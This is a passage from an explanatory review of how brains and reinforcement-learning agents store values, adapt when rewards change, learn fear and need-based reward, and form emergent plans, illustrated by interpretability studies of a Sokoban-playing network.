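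The crossing points varied, and those measured in one half of the trials predicted those in the other half (R = 0.44, p = 0.003). They also carried over to a second set of pictures with the same chances of reward, so the neurons weren't just responding to particular images. As the theory specifically predicts, neurons that responded more to good surprises than to bad when the outcome arrived tended to be optimistic when the cue appeared (R = 0.41, p = 0.008).

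In a second task, the best-fitting model allowed each neuron to have different learning rates for good and bad surprises, and different strengths of response to them. Rewards in this task changed every five to nine trials, and the recordings came from 240 anterior cingulate neurons. Both details match Miranda and colleagues' study, so the two papers probably share these recordings and are not fully independent.

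Muller and colleagues' evidence for distributional coding comes from one part of the prefrontal cortex. They found no clear sign of it in the other areas they studied, possibly because those areas had fewer suitable neurons. The result concerns what the brain stores about future reward, and both model-based and model-free learning could use that information.

### Do "value neurons" encode value?

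All these recordings rely on correlations between firing and a quantity that the researchers calculate, and such correlations can mislead. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018), Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein questioned earlier reports of neurons that encode the value of an action. Firing rates and values both tend to change slowly, so if a neuron's firing drifts upward during a session while the left option happens to improve, the two will correlate even if they are unrelated.

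Ordinary statistical tests treat each trial as independent evidence, which makes such coincidences look significant. Suppose firing and value are unrelated, but each retains 90% of its level from one trial to the next. By a standard approximation, 200 trials then provide about as much information about the correlation between firing and value as 21 independent trials. A test that treated all 200 as independent would wrongly identify about half of such neurons as value neurons, instead of the intended 5%.

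Researchers have responded in different ways. Shin and colleagues defended the existence of action-value signals in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021). Miranda and colleagues added slow trends and waves of several frequencies to their analysis to account for any drift in firing. To check whether this had worked, they matched each neuron's firing with the trials of a different session. The values a monkey learns on Tuesday can't affect a neuron's firing on Monday, so any correlation between them must be spurious. None of the signals of interest appeared in the mismatched data, which is good evidence that drift did not produce their main results.

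Another solution is to use values that don't drift. In Muller and colleagues' first task, each cue always had the same chance of reward, so the value on offer in each trial depended on which cues the monkey saw.

Neither precaution shows that a neuron encodes the value of an action rather than something related to it. When the left option improves, the animal also becomes more likely to choose it, so the activity of a neuron that encodes the policy will correlate with the value of going left. An experimenter could distinguish the two by making both options better by the same amount. The value of going left would rise, but its probability should stay roughly the same.

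## Artificial agents built with a value function

Programmers build a value function into most artificial agents that learn by reinforcement. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) treats the values of states and actions as basic quantities in reinforcement learning, which an agent can learn with or without a model of its environment. These values may not behave like an animal's when the worth of an outcome changes, depending on how the agent uses them.

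### Networks that output action values

Deep Q-learning became well known in the 2010s, when researchers used it to train programs that played Atari video games. A game has far too many possible screens for a table of values, so a neural network takes in the screen and outputs one number, Q(s,a), for each action. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, give the target for training:

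y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

The target y is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Training adjusts the network's weights to move Q(s,a), its estimate of the value of action a in state s, toward y. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. It stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on samples from that buffer.

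Suppose such an agent has learned the two-room task, in which going left usually leads to room A (worth 10) and going right usually leads to room B (worth 2). The agent takes one more step inside the room to collect the outcome. The experimenter then puts it directly into A, which is now worth −5. The replay buffer still contains old trips from the junction to A. When the network trains on one of these, the target uses the network's latest value for A, so the value of going left can fall without a new trip from the junction. Replay here works like the imagined trips of a Dyna agent.

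But the buffer also contains old visits to A that brought 10. If these make up 90% of the remembered visits, the network's value for A settles near 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5. The agent then values left at 7.2 and right at 3.3, so it still goes left. It switches only when more than about 53% of its remembered visits to A are new.

### An actor trained by a critic

In many later agents, the actor and the critic are separate networks. A common training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers have also used for language models. PPO learns from recent experience and then discards it, so it does not replay older experience.

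After a visit to the changed room, the critic may value A at −5, but the actor does not use the critic's values when it chooses, so it still goes left. If the critic still values the junction at 8.4, arriving in A produces an error of −5 − 8.4 = −13.4, and left becomes less probable. Without the earlier visit, the error on arriving in A would have been positive. The visit therefore speeds up relearning, but the actor still has to relearn.

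A critic can still contain a lot of information about the agent's environment. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO agent trained on Crafter, a simple survival game. The researchers changed one feature of a game state at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed. They conclude that after long training the critic forms an implicit environment model.

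This conclusion may be too strong. If the estimate rises when food appears near a hungry character, the critic has learned that food matters when the character is hungry. It could have learned this from past outcomes, without being able to predict the outcome of any particular action. Even if the critic could make such predictions, they would help the actor pass a revaluation test only if the actor used them.

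### Search that ends on stored values

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced the third design, MuZero, which plans ahead using a model of its environment that it learns instead of starting with the rules of the game. MuZero converts its observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that need not resemble the board or screen. From a hidden state and a possible action, it predicts the next hidden state and the reward. It also estimates the state's value and which actions look promising. It uses these predictions to search through possible futures, and relies on the estimated value wherever the search stops.

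MuZero set a new record on Atari games and matched the superhuman play of earlier programs at Go, chess and shogi. But its search can be wrong if a stored value is out of date. Suppose each of the two rooms has a hallway in front of it. The agent has learned that room A is now worth −5, but the hallway in front of A still has a stored value of 10 because the agent has not been back there.

| Where the search stops | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
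|---|---|---|---|
| At the hallways (stored values 10 and 2) | 8.4 | 3.6 | Left |
| In the rooms (current rewards −5 and 2) | −3.6 | 0.6 | Right |

The environment model is correct in both cases, but the shorter search fails because it never reaches the part of the model that has changed. An agent that plans on every move can therefore still behave as if it had a habit.

### A revaluation test for machines

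van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this problem into a test, inspired by the two-step task. An agent first learns a task with two end points, one worth 4 and the other 2. The better one then falls to 1. The agent learns about the change while confined to a small area around that end point, so it cannot practise going anywhere else. It then starts from the middle and should head for the end point worth 2.

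The score is the agent's total failures as it continues to train. An agent that immediately goes the right way scores 0, while one that fails every test for 1,000 training steps and then always succeeds scores 1,000. The results on a small grid were as follows.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Learns an environment model and recalculates all values | 0 |
| Learns an environment model but updates only the current state's value | 1,720 |
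| Stored action values only (Sarsa) | 14,920 |
| Predicts two steps ahead in a single jump | 24,870 |
| Predicts five steps ahead in a single jump | 34,770 |

The agents that predicted several steps in one jump did worst because their predictions were based on their old policy. A successor representation has the same weakness. The first agent still scored 0 when van Seijen and colleagues made it learn ten times more slowly, so the test does not simply measure how fast an agent learns.

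On a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to get a cart up a hill, MuZero scored 2,240 in its best setting, against 7,300 for a purely model-free agent (lower is better). Without the earlier training, MuZero in that setting had learned more slowly than the model-free agent, so it must have carried over something useful from that training. But its score was still well above the ideal of 0.

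The length of the task may partly explain this. MuZero ran 50 simulations before each move, and each simulation normally extends the search by at most one step. The end points were 80 to 120 steps away, so the search had to rely on stored values. Doubling the number of simulations made little difference, which would make sense if most of them explored alternatives close to the start.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, made the test stricter by asking whether an agent could adapt fully before it left the changed area. They compared two simple agents with the same kind of environment model. The agent that updated the value of a randomly chosen state after each step passed, while the one that updated only the state it was in failed. Wan and colleagues think MuZero fails partly for a similar reason,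 because it updates values only along the paths it has taken.

Some of the failing planners did worse than a model-free agent. The model-free agent kept going to the old end point and collected a reward of 1. These planners had lost their old preference without finding the new best route, so they mostly moved back and forth and got nothing.

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet, which plans with a learned environment model, and DreamerV2, which uses such a model to train an actor and critic on imagined experience. Each controlled a jointed arm from images, and neither adapted to the fall in reward despite having an environment model. When the agents kept their old experiences, they continued to overestimate the reduced reward. When the experimenters cleared the replay buffer, DreamerV2's environment model learned the new reward but became very inaccurate for other areas. Training a network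 on one area can overwrite what it learned about others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

One solution is to forget selectively. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports that PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a deep version of Dyna could adapt to local changes in reward when new experiences replaced old ones from the same area. The agents kept their experiences from other areas, which they need in order to work out the consequences of the change using the environment model.

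### Habits and planning in recent agents

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent based on DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2. The agent monitors how well it predicts what will happen next and discards old experiences when its predictions suddenly get worse. This helps when actions start to have different effects. It might not help in a devaluation test, where only the value of the outcome changes. An agent would also need to monitor its errors in predicting reward.

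*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) offers a rare direct comparison of planning and a stored policy in the same agent. A robot learns what counts as reward by observing demonstrations, so its reward estimates change during training. The faster they change, the further the stored policy lags behind the best plan. Early in training, the planner succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the policy alone. Once the reward estimates settled, the policy did better.

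This resembles the theory of Daw, Niv and Dayan, in which animals plan early in training and later rely on stored values because planning is noisier. The robot's planner also made errors that practice did not remove, because it averaged several candidate plans and the average could be worse than the best one. But the robot's policy had learned from the planner's data, so the result is closer to cooperation than to competition between separate learners.

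Other engineers build habits into agents to save computation. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) describes a fast policy trained to match a slower planner. The policy uses only the current state, while the planner also uses an imagined sequence of future states. If the value of an outcome changed, the planner could in principle respond first, and the policy would need more training to match it again.

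The values an agent has already learned can also affect what it learns next. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained agents to pursue one kind of object and then another, and tested which unfamiliar objects they preferred. Features of the first goal remained attractive even if the second goal did not include them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the second goal's new feature became less attractive than it otherwise would have.

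A simple prediction-error rule would produce this pattern. Suppose an agent adds up the values of an object's features, with red already worth 8 and square worth 0, and it earns 10 for reaching a red square. The rule splits the error of 2 equally between the features, so red ends up at 9 and square at 1. If both had started at 0, each would have ended up at 5. Rats similarly learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts what follows.

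*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a machine version of the devaluation test to study habits in psychiatric patients. Experimenters would train an agent to earn an outcome, then either set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase or tell the agent that the outcome was worthless. These methods test different things, since an agent might respond to the statement but fail to draw the same conclusion from experience. According to the paper, behaviour alone would reveal little, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. The experiment therefore relies on interventions, an advantage of using a machine.

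### Reward as the reduction of a need

Most artificial agents get the same reward for an outcome whatever condition they are in. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, developed by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, reward depends on the agent's simulated body. The agent has a set point for each bodily quantity, such as salt or water, and a drive that measures how far it is from all of them:

D(H) = ( Σᵢ |Hᵢ* − Hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

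r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, Hᵢ* is its set point, and K is what the agent takes in. The numbers n and m determine how the drive grows with distance from the set point. Reward is the amount by which the drive falls, much as in Ozawa and colleagues' model of dopamine in mice.

When there is only one quantity and n and m are both 1, the drive is the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for salt is 100 and a dose supplies 20. At a level of 100, the dose raises the distance from 0 to 20, so the reward is −20. At 70, the dose cuts the distance from 30 to 10, so the reward is +20. At 90, the dose brings the level to 110, so the distance stays at 10 and the reward is 0.

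If n is 2 instead, the same dose brings a reward of 800 at a level of 70 and 2,000 at a level of 40, so a larger need makes the dose more rewarding, as it often does for animals.

### Why a cue keeps its old value

This explains why the taste of salt becomes rewarding, but not why Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever before tasting salt again. Suppose an agent learns about a cue for salt while its salt level is 100, and the cue's stored value settles at −20. If the level then falls to 70, salt would bring a reward of +20, but the cue's stored value stays at −20 until the agent receives salt again.

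The first dose produces an error of 20 − (−20) = 40. With a learning rate of 0.1, this raises the cue's value to −16. If the experimenter returns the agent to a level of 70 before each trial, the cue's value becomes positive only after the seventh dose, whereas the rats changed their behaviour before their first dose.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, by Zhang and colleagues (2009), solves this by recalculating the cue's attraction whenever it appears. The formula given earlier for the salt lever is one version of a more general equation:

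Ṽ(s) = r̃(r,κ) + γV(s′)

Here r̃ is the learned reward r adjusted for the bodily state κ. The version for the salt lever adds log κ to r, so a bad value can become good. The other version multiplies r by κ, which suits a change in strength. For example, a sugar cue worth 2 rises to 6 when κ is 3 and falls to 0.2 when κ is 0.1.

A negative κ could also make a bad outcome good, but Zhang and colleagues reject this because it would reverse the animal's preferences among similar outcomes. If weak, medium and strong salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would make the strongest the best. Adding 4, which corresponds to a κ of about 55, gives 3, 2 and 1, so the weakest remains the best.

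Homeostatic reward instead predicts that the ranking of the doses reverses when the level falls far enough. At the set point of 100, doses of 10, 20 and 30 bring rewards of −10, −20 and −30, but at a level of 70 they bring +10, +20 and +30. An experimenter could compare the two accounts by training animals with a separate cue for each concentration and presenting the cues when the animals first need salt.

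Each need has its own κ, but the equation does not calculate it from the body's condition, so the modeller has to supply it.

Zhang and colleagues support their account with recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the ventral striatum. Rats learned that one tone came before very salty water and another before sugar water. After the experimenters depleted the rats of salt, but before the rats had tasted salt in that state, the salt tone triggered at least as much firing as the sugar tone.

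In another experiment, two tones came in sequence before sugar. With sugar worth 10 and γ at 0.9, the first tone is worth 9 and the second 10. If a drug raises κ to 2, the equation doubles the second tone's attraction to 20 but leaves the first's at 9, because only the second comes just before the reward. Both amphetamine and earlier repeated doses of it mainly increased firing to the second tone, as the equation predicts. The equation also fits the finding that hunger affected rats' opening of a food flap more immediately than their pressing of a lever several steps earlier.

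*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) applies part of this idea to an artificial agent. A Pavlovian value influences the agent's choice among learned actions, so a cue can affect what the agent does even when it has not learned which action produces the outcome. To react like the salt rats, the agent would also need a Pavlovian value that depends on its current needs.

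### Storing the outcome separately from the need

As the salt rats may have done, an agent could avoid the problem by storing what a cue predicts and combining it with its current need. van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, propose a simple version of this. They define motivation m as the set point minus the current level, and multiply it by the stored estimate V of how much the outcome supplies:

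current value = m × V

Motivation (m) also affects learning, because V changes in proportion to m² × (r − V), where r is the amount received. In the simulations, m was 2 for an animal short of salt and 0.2 for one near its set point, so the animal short of salt learned 100 times as fast.

The model reproduced some dopamine recordings by Cone and colleagues. Rats that learned about a salt cue while short of salt had a dopamine response to the cue when they were tested short of salt, but not when they had enough. Rats that learned while they had enough salt had a dopamine response to the salt itself, but not to the cue, when they later needed salt. A standard prediction error ignores bodily state, so it would give the same response in every case.

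The last result seems to conflict with the behaviour of the salt rats, which learned about the lever when they did not need salt and still approached it later. The model could account for both results if the salt rats were well above their set point during training. With m at −1, an animal learns V normally but finds the cue unpleasant, and the same V makes the cue attractive when m rises to 2. The simulations did not test this possible explanation. The two experiments also measured different things, and an animal might approach a cue without a large dopamine response.

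### Simulations of salt appetite

Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, simulated animals that could drink salty water or do nothing. Each started with no salt and a set point of 50. After about 20 trials, the animal drank nearly every time. It passed its set point after about 80 trials, learned to stop, and began drinking again around trial 140, when its salt level had fallen. Over time, it kept its salt level near the set point. However, it learned a single value for drinking, whatever its bodily state, so it had to relearn whether to drink each time its needs changed.

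The model also reproduced an experiment with salt-deprived mice. Putting salt water directly into their stomachs did not significantly reduce how much they later drank, but a constant salty taste did. Uchida and colleagues explained this by calculating reward from the amount of salt the taste predicts, not the amount that reaches the body. They also reproduced tests in which needs for water and salt interact.

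*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) simulates rats choosing between salts. Real rats that lack sodium drink lithium chloride as readily as ordinary salt, because the two taste alike, but mostly avoid potassium chloride. The simulated rats did the same. The match is partly by design, because the researchers assumed that sodium and lithium start with the same predicted benefit and adjusted the model to fit the rats' avoidance of potassium.

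The comparison with dopamine is a better test because the model was not fitted to those recordings. The model's prediction errors were larger for the first five doses of salt than for the last five, as dopamine responses were in rats. Sodium and lithium also produced positive errors, while potassium did not. But the recordings came from only a few animals, so finding no significant difference between model and data does not show that they match precisely.

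The model makes two testable predictions. When sodium and lithium are both available, rats should learn to expect only about half of sodium's true benefit, because the same taste is sometimes followed by sodium and sometimes by lithium, which does not help. Rats with access only to lithium should drink it at first and then stop.

Duriez and colleagues suggest that their theory also accounts for incentive salience, since bodily state affects the value of actions. In their equations, however, an action's value changes only after the agent takes it. Neither simulation explains how an old cue could become attractive before the first taste.

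### Learning to fear

Lipton and colleagues point out that a deep Q-learning agent rarely encounters a disaster once it has learned to avoid it. New experiences then push examples of the disaster out of its replay buffer, its network forgets the danger, and the agent makes the same mistake again. A large penalty does not help, because the network forgets the penalty too. An agent that stored its values in a table would not have this problem, since updating one state's value would leave the others unchanged.

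Their solution, which they call intrinsic fear, is a second network that predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the agent saves the states just before it in a separate danger buffer. It saves states from safer periods in another buffer, and trains the second network equally on both. The prediction lowers the target for the action values:

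y = r + maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

Lipton and colleagues write this equation without a discount factor. Here λ (lambda) sets the strength of the fear. Suppose a cliff path has a future value of 10 and a danger prediction of 0.9, while an inland path has a future value of 7 and a danger prediction of 0.02. With λ at 5 and no immediate reward, the target is 5.5 for the cliff path and 6.9 for the inland path, so the agent learns to go inland.

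The penalty could make an agent too cautious, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states with a probability of at most ε (epsilon), an accurate danger predictor lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 5 and ε at 0.001, the loss is at most 0.005. If ε rises to 0.2, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because the average reward can never fall by more than 1. The method therefore suits tasks in which a good agent rarely needs to enter dangerous states.

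In two simple tasks, agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely, while ordinary deep Q-learning agents kept repeating them. Several Atari games served as further tests, with each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward in Seaquest, and earned more reward and lost fewer lives in Asteroids. The improvement was largest in Freeway. But the programmer has to specify what counts as a catastrophe, and the agent has to experience some before it can predict them.

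The agent may also stay afraid of something that has become safe. If a state makes up 1% of the danger buffer and 0.1% of the safe buffer, a well-trained predictor gives it a danger of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. Safe visits would lower this figure, but an agent that avoids the state rarely visits it. Animals and people can keep avoiding a harmless situation for the same reason.

A related design, the safety critic, estimates each action's risk of harm separately from its expected reward, and the agent excludes actions whose risk is above a chosen limit. If the cliff path has a risk of 12% and the limit is 5%, the agent goes inland. Raising the limit to 20% would let it take the cliff path immediately, whereas changing λ in the intrinsic-fear agent would have no effect until that agent had relearned its action values. But a safety critic is no better at detecting that the cliff itself has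 become safe, because its risk estimate can also be out of date.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to build an agent that could learn to avoid disaster without experiencing it first. They drew on the way young animals learn fears from their parents. Their agent receives a few examples of dangerous behaviour, each a short sequence of images, and stores them. As it explores, it compares the last few images it has seen with these examples and receives a penalty when they are similar. Using sequences helps it recognise when it is moving toward danger, so it need not avoid every scene that contains a car.

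Sanchez and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated street where it had to reach a goal without leaving the pavement. Stepping into the road ended the attempt but gave no negative reward, so an ordinary agent would get no direct signal that the road was bad. The fear signal discouraged the agent from going there. By changing the threshold for activating the signal, they produced a range of behaviours that they compare to generalised anxiety disorder. The comparison is limited to avoidance in this one environment, and is of little use for understanding the persistent worry that people with the disorder experience.

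## Neural networks that learn to plan without being given a model

MuZero looks ahead because its programmers built it to learn a model of its environment and search with it. Other networks have no built-in model or search procedure. Model-free training only adjusts their connections so that they earn more reward, yet some come to behave as if they had such a model. Researchers have studied this by examining networks' choices in simple tasks and the internal activity of networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

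### Learning with frozen weights

A recurrent neural network feeds its activity back into itself, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the present one. Its weights, the strengths of its connections, normally change only during training. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) showed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that slow changes to the weights can create a second, faster kind of learning that happens entirely in the network's activity. This is called meta-reinforcement learning.

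At the slow level, an actor-critic method uses prediction errors to adjust the network's weights as it works through many versions of a task. Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024), in *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, explain that the network receives its last action, last reward and current observation as inputs. No fixed response earns much reward because the best action differs between versions, so training favours weights that let the network, at the fast level, carry recent results forward and use them to choose its next action.

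A single unit shows how fixed weights can learn. Suppose its activity V is always 0.9 times its previous activity plus 0.1 times the latest reward r:

V ← 0.9V + 0.1r = V + 0.1 × ( r − V )

This is the usual update for a stored value with a learning rate of 0.1. A win raises V from 0.5 to 0.55 without changing either weight. Slow training sets the two weights and therefore the learning rate. If rewards changed often, training might settle on weights of 0.5 and 0.5 instead.

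Wang and colleagues froze the weights of a trained network and gave it the two-step task. Its choices were model-based, in that it tended to switch after a rare transition and a win. DeepMind (2018), where the researchers worked, stresses that the network could still adapt to new tasks with its weights frozen. Wang and colleagues propose that the brain works similarly, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then does the fast learning. If so, a model-free training signal could produce an animal that makes model-based choices.

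However, the network could make these choices without looking ahead, because its long training could have taught it a simple rule of the kind Akam and colleagues describe. Ji-An and Mattar (2022) noted in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* that it was unclear which algorithm emerges in these networks.

Training on many versions of a task also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn everything relevant about its environment. Sandbrink and Summerfield describe a task in which an agent can either watch which option pays, without earning anything, or bet without seeing the result. In some versions, the environment often replaces the agent's bet with a random one, so watching is less useful. Ordinary meta-trained networks did not learn to account for this. Networks succeeded when the researchers also trained them to predict how much control they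 had.

### A test in mice

If the brain learns at two levels, blocking synaptic changes should stop an animal from improving at a task over weeks, but not stop a trained animal from adjusting its choices from trial to trial. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this in the orbitofrontal cortex, which is at the front of the brain, just above the eyes.

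Hattori and colleagues trained mice to lick a left or right spout for water. On each trial, the two spouts had either a 60% and a 10% chance of having water, or a 52.5% and a 17.5% chance. These chances changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. The researchers also trained recurrent networks on the task, changing their weights only between sessions of 500 trials. Over many sessions, both the mice and the networks learned to base their choices on recent rewards.

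The researchers then used light to block an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen their synapses. They did this after every choice for 30 sessions in five mice. These mice did as well as five control mice for the first five days, but then fell behind. In five other mice that had already mastered the task, the same treatment made no detectable difference. When the researchers silenced the area's activity before a choice, however, trained mice largely ignored past rewards and relied on a preference for one side. They mostly recovered by the next trial.

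This is good causal evidence for two levels of learning, though the fast level might use forms of synaptic change that the treatment did not block. It is not evidence of planning, because a learner with two stored values, one for each spout, could do the task.

The networks took advantage of one feature of the task that the mice seemed to miss. A loaded spout stayed loaded until the animal collected the water. If a spout has a 10% chance of being loaded on each trial, the chance that it holds water after nine trials without a visit is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, slightly better than the 60% for the other spout. The networks learned to alternate between spouts, but they could have learned to switch now and then without representing why it helps.

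Hattori and colleagues also looked for values in the activity of the mice's brains and the networks. They decoded the difference between the values of left and right, the sum of the two, and the value of the side last chosen. To avoid mistaking slow drift for a value signal, they decoded changes between neighbouring trials. All three signals grew stronger in the networks during training, but in the mice only the sum and the value of the last choice did. They estimated the values by fitting a learning model to behaviour, so the decoding shows what information the activity contains, but not that the brain calculates values as the model does.

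### Habits as short descriptions

Wang and colleagues used one network to explain how model-free training could produce model-based choices. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, used two networks to explain why an agent might have both habits and planning. Their agent earns reward but pays a cost for complicated behaviour. Training maximises

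E(R) − λ × ( L(π₀) + L(π|π₀) )

Here E(R) is the expected total reward, and λ sets the size of the penalty on complexity. The control policy π determines the agent's actions. The default policy π₀ is a simpler summary of what the control policy usually does. L(π₀) is the length of a description of the default policy, and L(π|π₀) is the extra information needed to describe how the control policy differs from it.

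Suppose the default policy goes left 90% of the time. If the control policy does the same, the extra information is zero. If it goes left only 10% of the time, the extra information is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.25 units of reward, so departing from the default is worthwhile only if it increases reward by more than that.

Both networks receive the same inputs, but noise added to the default network's activity makes it harder for that network to use them all. In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two goals the agent had to go to, and one goal came up more often. The default network learned to ignore the cue. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more common goal.

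Moskovitz and colleagues then trained the agent on a two-step task in which the transitions sometimes swapped, with a cue signaling each swap. With carefully chosen settings, the control policy looked model-based and the default policy looked model-free. Removing the control network made the agent's choices less model-based. But under many other settings, the two policies showed mixed patterns, and either one could be mainly model-based, model-free or repetitive. The theory is therefore compatible with a division between planning and habit but does not predict one in general.

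The reward term in the equation depends on the control policy, while the default policy learns to summarise the control policy's behaviour. Choices that look model-free can therefore come from a simplified copy of a planner, without stored values. The agent also became slower to abandon an action after long training, because the default policy had copied the action and departing from the default carried a penalty. When reward no longer depended on the action, removing the default network reduced this delay.

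### Decoding plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays the game well after model-free training. It runs its three layers three times before each move. Like a planner, it plays better if given extra time before it starts, but this improvement alone doesn't show how it uses that time.

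In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside one of these networks. They used probes, which are small predictors trained on a network's internal activity to test what information that activity contains. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it and, if so, from which direction it would next do so. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction it would next push one.

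The simplest probes used only the activity for a single square and had 160 parameters, so they had little capacity to compute a solution themselves. They predicted future moves far better than similar probes given the board instead of the network's activity. When Bush and colleagues combined the predictions for all the squares, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

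The researchers could also watch these routes form. In some examples, a route grew forward from a box, and in others it grew backward from a target. Sometimes a direct route appeared first, and then a longer one that avoided an obstacle replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its decoded plan came to predict its later actions more accurately.

### Changing the plan

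A probe might detect information that the network does not use. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity in puzzles with a short and a long route. On the short route, they added the activity pattern for "never go here" or "never push a box here". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the first move. They counted a trial as successful if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives results for 200 puzzles of each type, with similar-sized patterns from untrained probes as a control.

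| Change to the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Redirect the agent, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect a box, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Redirect a box, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These results are stronger evidence of planning than the choices in the two-step task, because they show that changing the represented moves changes behaviour. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan also shifted to the new route, which would be hard to explain if the intervention had only triggered a different first move. But the puzzles were specially designed, and the researchers kept marking the short route as closed throughout each trial.

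In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test, using ordinary difficult puzzles and another network of the same design. Their box probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. When they altered the network's activity so that the probe indicated a different push, the agent made that push 49% of the time. In 82.5% of cases, they could redirect the box in at least one of the other three directions without an obvious dead end. Changing the agent's own planned steps had much less effect, with corresponding figures of 7% and 21%. The plan for the boxes therefore seems to matter more, and the agent's steps may mostly follow from it.

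If the researchers made the network start a poor plan and then stopped intervening, it usually found a better one. A planner should do this, but it makes the success rate of an intervention an imperfect measure of how much the network relies on its plan.

### Extra time to think

Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the network six extra thinking steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. During these steps, the network processed the same board repeatedly but could not move, and the plans it represented became longer and more accurate. The network solved some puzzles only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in these puzzles, sometimes blocking the others. Success fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

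The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. In most cases, it seemed to benefit from the extra time rather than the walk. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a puzzle, and about 75% of the early ones disappeared when the network was given six thinking steps beforehand. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long pause, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of puzzles.

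The researchers also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty. These networks replaced many of their circling steps with pauses, which makes it less likely that the circles were just mistakes. Finishing a puzzle earned 10 points, so a few wasted steps could be worthwhile if they prevented an irreversible error. Model-free training could therefore reward delay without being designed to teach planning.

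### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how this network forms its plans. The network's activity consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number for every square on the board. The researchers found that 59 of these channels represent future movement. For example, a high number for a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

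To test their labels, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 movement channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To check whether this difference was due only to the number of channels erased, they also erased a random 37 of the 59 movement channels, and the success rate still fell by 41.3%.

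The network extends a route with small sets of weights that it applies at every square. Some sets copy a planned push to the next square in the same direction, while others start a turn. It extends routes both forward from boxes and backward from targets. If a box is eight squares from a target and each pass extends each part of the route by one square, the two parts meet after four passes, compared with eight if the network extended the route from only one end.

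Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same weights carry this activity back along a blocked route, erasing its last few steps and letting another route develop. If two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

These weights contain part of an environment model, because they represent how a push changes a box's position. The researchers could use them to predict the effect of changing the network. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but strengthening its route-extending weights by 40% enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

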